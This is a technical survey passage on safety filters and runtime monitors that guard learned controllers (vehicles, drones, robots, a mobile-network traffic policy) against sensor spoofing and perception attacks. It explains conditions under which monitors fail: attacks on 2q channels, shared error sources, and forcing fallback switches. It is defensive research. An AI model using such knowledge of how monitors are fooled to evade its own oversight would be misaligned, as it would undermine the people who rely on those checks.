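Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put the margin into a general form. Suppose a vehicle has to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle at distance d. The barrier function is h = d − 2, and the usual rule limits the vehicle's speed to

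speed ≤ k(d − 2)

With k = 0.5 per second, the limit is 3 metres per second at 8 metres and falls to zero at 2 metres. A false reading of 12 metres raises it to 5 metres per second. If the distance estimate d̂ can be wrong by at most ε, the measurement-robust rule is

speed ≤ k(d̂ − 2 − ε)

With ε = 5 metres, a reading of 12 now allows only 2.5 metres per second, which is safe at the true distance of 8. For more complicated machines, the correction also grows with the size of the control action, because a strong action does more harm when its effect depends on a state that was measured wrongly. Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested it on a real Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021).

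These guarantees depend on ε. Engineers can measure a sensor's errors in ordinary use, but an attacker can cause larger ones. In the lidar tests by Jin and colleagues, interference shifted points by about 10 centimetres at most, which a small distance margin could cover. But it also made whole cars disappear, and a distance margin can't correct for a missing car.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel of an image. A verification program calculates every state estimate that the perception network could produce from images within that limit, and a filter then chooses an action for the worst of the states corresponding to those estimates. In a simulated taxiing test, altered images steered an unprotected aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline and off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and the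 calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step.

The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021, or about 2% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Clearly visible coloured bands would change pixels by more than that. A higher limit would cover them, but it would also enlarge the set of possible states, and the proof requires that set to stay fairly small when the system is close to being unsafe.

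Large sets of possible states make steering especially difficult. If a robot may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of an obstacle's centre, the safe direction differs and the filter may find no good way around. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters that look for one action safe in every possible state tend to become overcautious in this way. With filters that add a correction to a single estimate, the robot tends to collide as the error grows.

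Their own filter compromises by assuming the worst about how the machine will move by itself, but using the single estimate to judge what an action will do. A learned version guided a real Go2 robot through obstacles despite position drift that made the robot collide when it used an ordinary barrier filter. This version has no formal guarantee, and the drift was ordinary error rather than an attack.

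A shield can account for how often a perception model is wrong instead of how large its errors are. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to estimate how often the model confuses one state with another, and puts an interval around each rate. The shield permits an action only if it is probably safe for every rate in these intervals. But the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker pushes a rate outside its interval, for example by making a camera miss an obstacle every time when the data put the miss rate at 1% to 3%.

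### Margins for a limited number of bad sensors

Other barrier methods put no limit on the size of the error, but assume the attacker controls only a few sensors. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) calculate every state that would fit the readings if up to s sensors were giving false values. A filter then looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that would be safe in all those states.

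The secure safety filter that Tan and colleagues built for drones can work without identifying which sensor reading is correct. Their drone had two readings of each position and velocity, and had to stay within 3 metres of the centre along each axis. If one position reading is 2.9 metres and the other is 0.7, the filter can't determine which is right, but a velocity that is safe at 2.9 metres is also safe at 0.7.

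The researchers falsified one reading in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the real drone left the permitted area when they held the reading at 2.5 metres, scaled it to a quarter of its true value or shifted it by 1.5 metres, but not when they added noise. The secure filter brought the drone back in all three cases.

The guarantee assumes that at most one of the eight readings is false, that noise in the others is limited, and that at least one action is safe for all plausible states. The last assumption is hard to check in advance, so the drone stopped moving whenever the filter found no such action. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to nonlinear systems.

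Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, assume instead that the designer can list every set of sensors that might fail together. For each set, a separate Kalman filter estimates the robot's state without using those sensors, and the robot looks for an action that is safe under all the estimates. If there is none, it compares each estimate with others that ignore two sets at once, and drops the estimate if they conflict.

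This suits interference well because each set can contain all the sensors that one source could reach. With five possible sources, the robot needs 15 filters. It must also be able to track the state without the sensors in any two sets, which is hard when one source can reach many sensors.

### The result from radio networks

Al-Eryani derived necessary and sufficient conditions for one kind of monitor. In the system studied, a learned policy moves traffic between the cells of a mobile network, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback before a cell overloads. The attacker can set the readings from any q measurement channels to any values and can also influence the policy.

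Al-Eryani's main theorem assumes no measurement noise and no switching delay. It covers monitors that leave the policy in control as long as the network is inside a chosen trigger region. Such a monitor keeps the network safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the readings still determine the quantities in the safety rule after any 2q channels are removed. Tan, Ong and colleagues had already used this condition, along with other assumptions, to prove that a safe controller exists. Al-Eryani's proof shows that the condition is necessary for monitors of this kind.

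The number 2q arises for the same reason as in correcting false readings. Without the condition, an attacker could produce two histories with identical readings, one inside the trigger region and the other leaving the safe region. A monitor that must not interrupt the first then can't interrupt the second either. The proof that the condition is necessary also requires that the policy can push the network into the hidden state, which it could not do in a six-cell network where it controlled only one or two cells.

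#### From a failure rate to an abrupt loss

Earlier guarantees for imperfect monitors assumed random errors. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous state in 1,000, and the machine enters ten such states a year. The monitor would then miss one dangerous state per century on average, and a slightly worse monitor would miss slightly more. An attacker who can make a dangerous state look safe can cause a miss on every attempt, so this average doesn't measure the risk from an attack. The guarantee holds in full while the attacker controls up to a certain number of channels, and is lost once they control one more.

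In Al-Eryani's test network, with six cells and eight channels, that number was one. The experiment simulated an attack on two channels against five monitors, without noise. A load deviation of 1 counts as an overload:

| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one state that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Uses a least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
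| Switches as soon as the readings are ambiguous | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches if any state that fits is outside the trigger region | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Does the same, but ignores the delay in its estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

In the first row, the monitor's estimate was 65 times too small when the network left the safe region at step 16. The least-squares monitor withstood this attack, but the theorem shows that it cannot be guaranteed to withstand every attack on two channels.

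Checking every state that fits the readings is the best of these approaches, because the true state is always among them. It also interrupts the policy later than a monitor that switches at any ambiguity. But an attacker who moves the network towards the edge of the trigger region can still force a switch whenever they like. In the last row, the estimate comes from a series of readings and describes the state at the start of the series, so a monitor that doesn't project it forward acts too late.

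With limited noise, the same approach still keeps the network safe, but it may interrupt the policy needlessly. If the total noise over the series of readings is at most v, the safety quantity can differ between two possible states by up to

D = 2v/γ

where γ measures how strongly that quantity still affects the readings after removing any 2q channels. To let the policy run freely up to a deviation of 0.2, the monitor has to set its trigger at 0.2 + D or higher. In one configuration γ was 0.913 and the trigger was 0.3, so the monitor could tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. D plays the same role here as the 5-metre margin in the braking example.

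The attacker needs an accurate model of the network. Random errors of 1% in that model made the attack detectable in 92% of 400 trials, and errors of 0.5% made it detectable in 76%.

#### How far it carries beyond networks

The proof applies to any machine with a linear model and a fixed set of corrupted channels, not just to phones. Both restrictions matter for robots, because most robots are nonlinear and an attacker could change which channels are corrupted. The measurements come from simulations of small networks, and Al-Eryani puts more weight on the mechanisms than on the numbers.

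The limit that Wan and colleagues prove applies to any monitor, because it requires neither a linear model nor a count of bad channels. The guarantee of safety when enough channels are uncorrupted is less general and has to be proved again for each kind of machine.

The theorem also assumes that the fallback can restore the network from any state in its recoverable region. Al-Eryani tested the fallback's limits with an attacker who reports truthfully but creates real traffic. The monitor switched correctly every time. The network stayed safe with two extra sessions per period, but with five it failed because the fallback couldn't handle the load.

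### Giving the monitor its own sensors

The natural remedy is to give the monitor a sensor that the policy doesn't use. If the policy's lidar reads 12 metres but the monitor's radar reads 8, the monitor brakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of the same system share its design faults, and that different algorithms or types of sensor have fewer failures in common.

The monitor also needs a sensible rule for combining its sensors' outputs. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that requires a majority of independent perception systems to confirm each object in a zone around the vehicle. The zone depends on the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This works well against phantom objects. But if interference hides a pedestrian from two of three systems, the monitor rejects the third system's correct detection. Braking when any system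 detects an object is safer in that case, though an attacker then has to fool only one system to stop the vehicle.

Separate sensors help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and a deliberate attacker would look for a source of error that they share. Suppose each of two sensors gives a dangerously false reading in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong together in one hour out of 100 million. If 1% of the errors come from a source that affects both sensors at once, they are wrong together in about one hour out of a million, which is 100 times as often.

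*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a failure in shared power, memory, scheduling or state estimation can disable both a policy and its safeguards. A monitor with its own radar is therefore not independent if it takes the vehicle's speed from the policy's state estimator.

In the drone experiment by Tan and colleagues, the filter's ability to respond to a false signal depends on where the signal enters. In the flight tests, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and the researchers falsified one of the two after copying. The filter responded to the disagreement between them. Real interference with the drone's satellite receiver would have affected both copies equally, leaving no disagreement for the filter to detect. The researchers plan to test independent estimates and physical attacks next.

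A monitor with no sensors of its own is the least able to detect sensor errors. Al-Eryani tested one that scored several learned programs on how well their reports agreed with one another. When only one program was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but when false measurements misled all the programs consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network's load reached 35 times the safe limit.

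The best protection is a monitor sensor that works on a different physical principle and has its own shielding, wiring and power. If one source of interference might still reach both sensors, a reference channel in the monitor's sensor could reveal it even when the two readings agree. The monitor could then slow the vehicle until the interference stopped.
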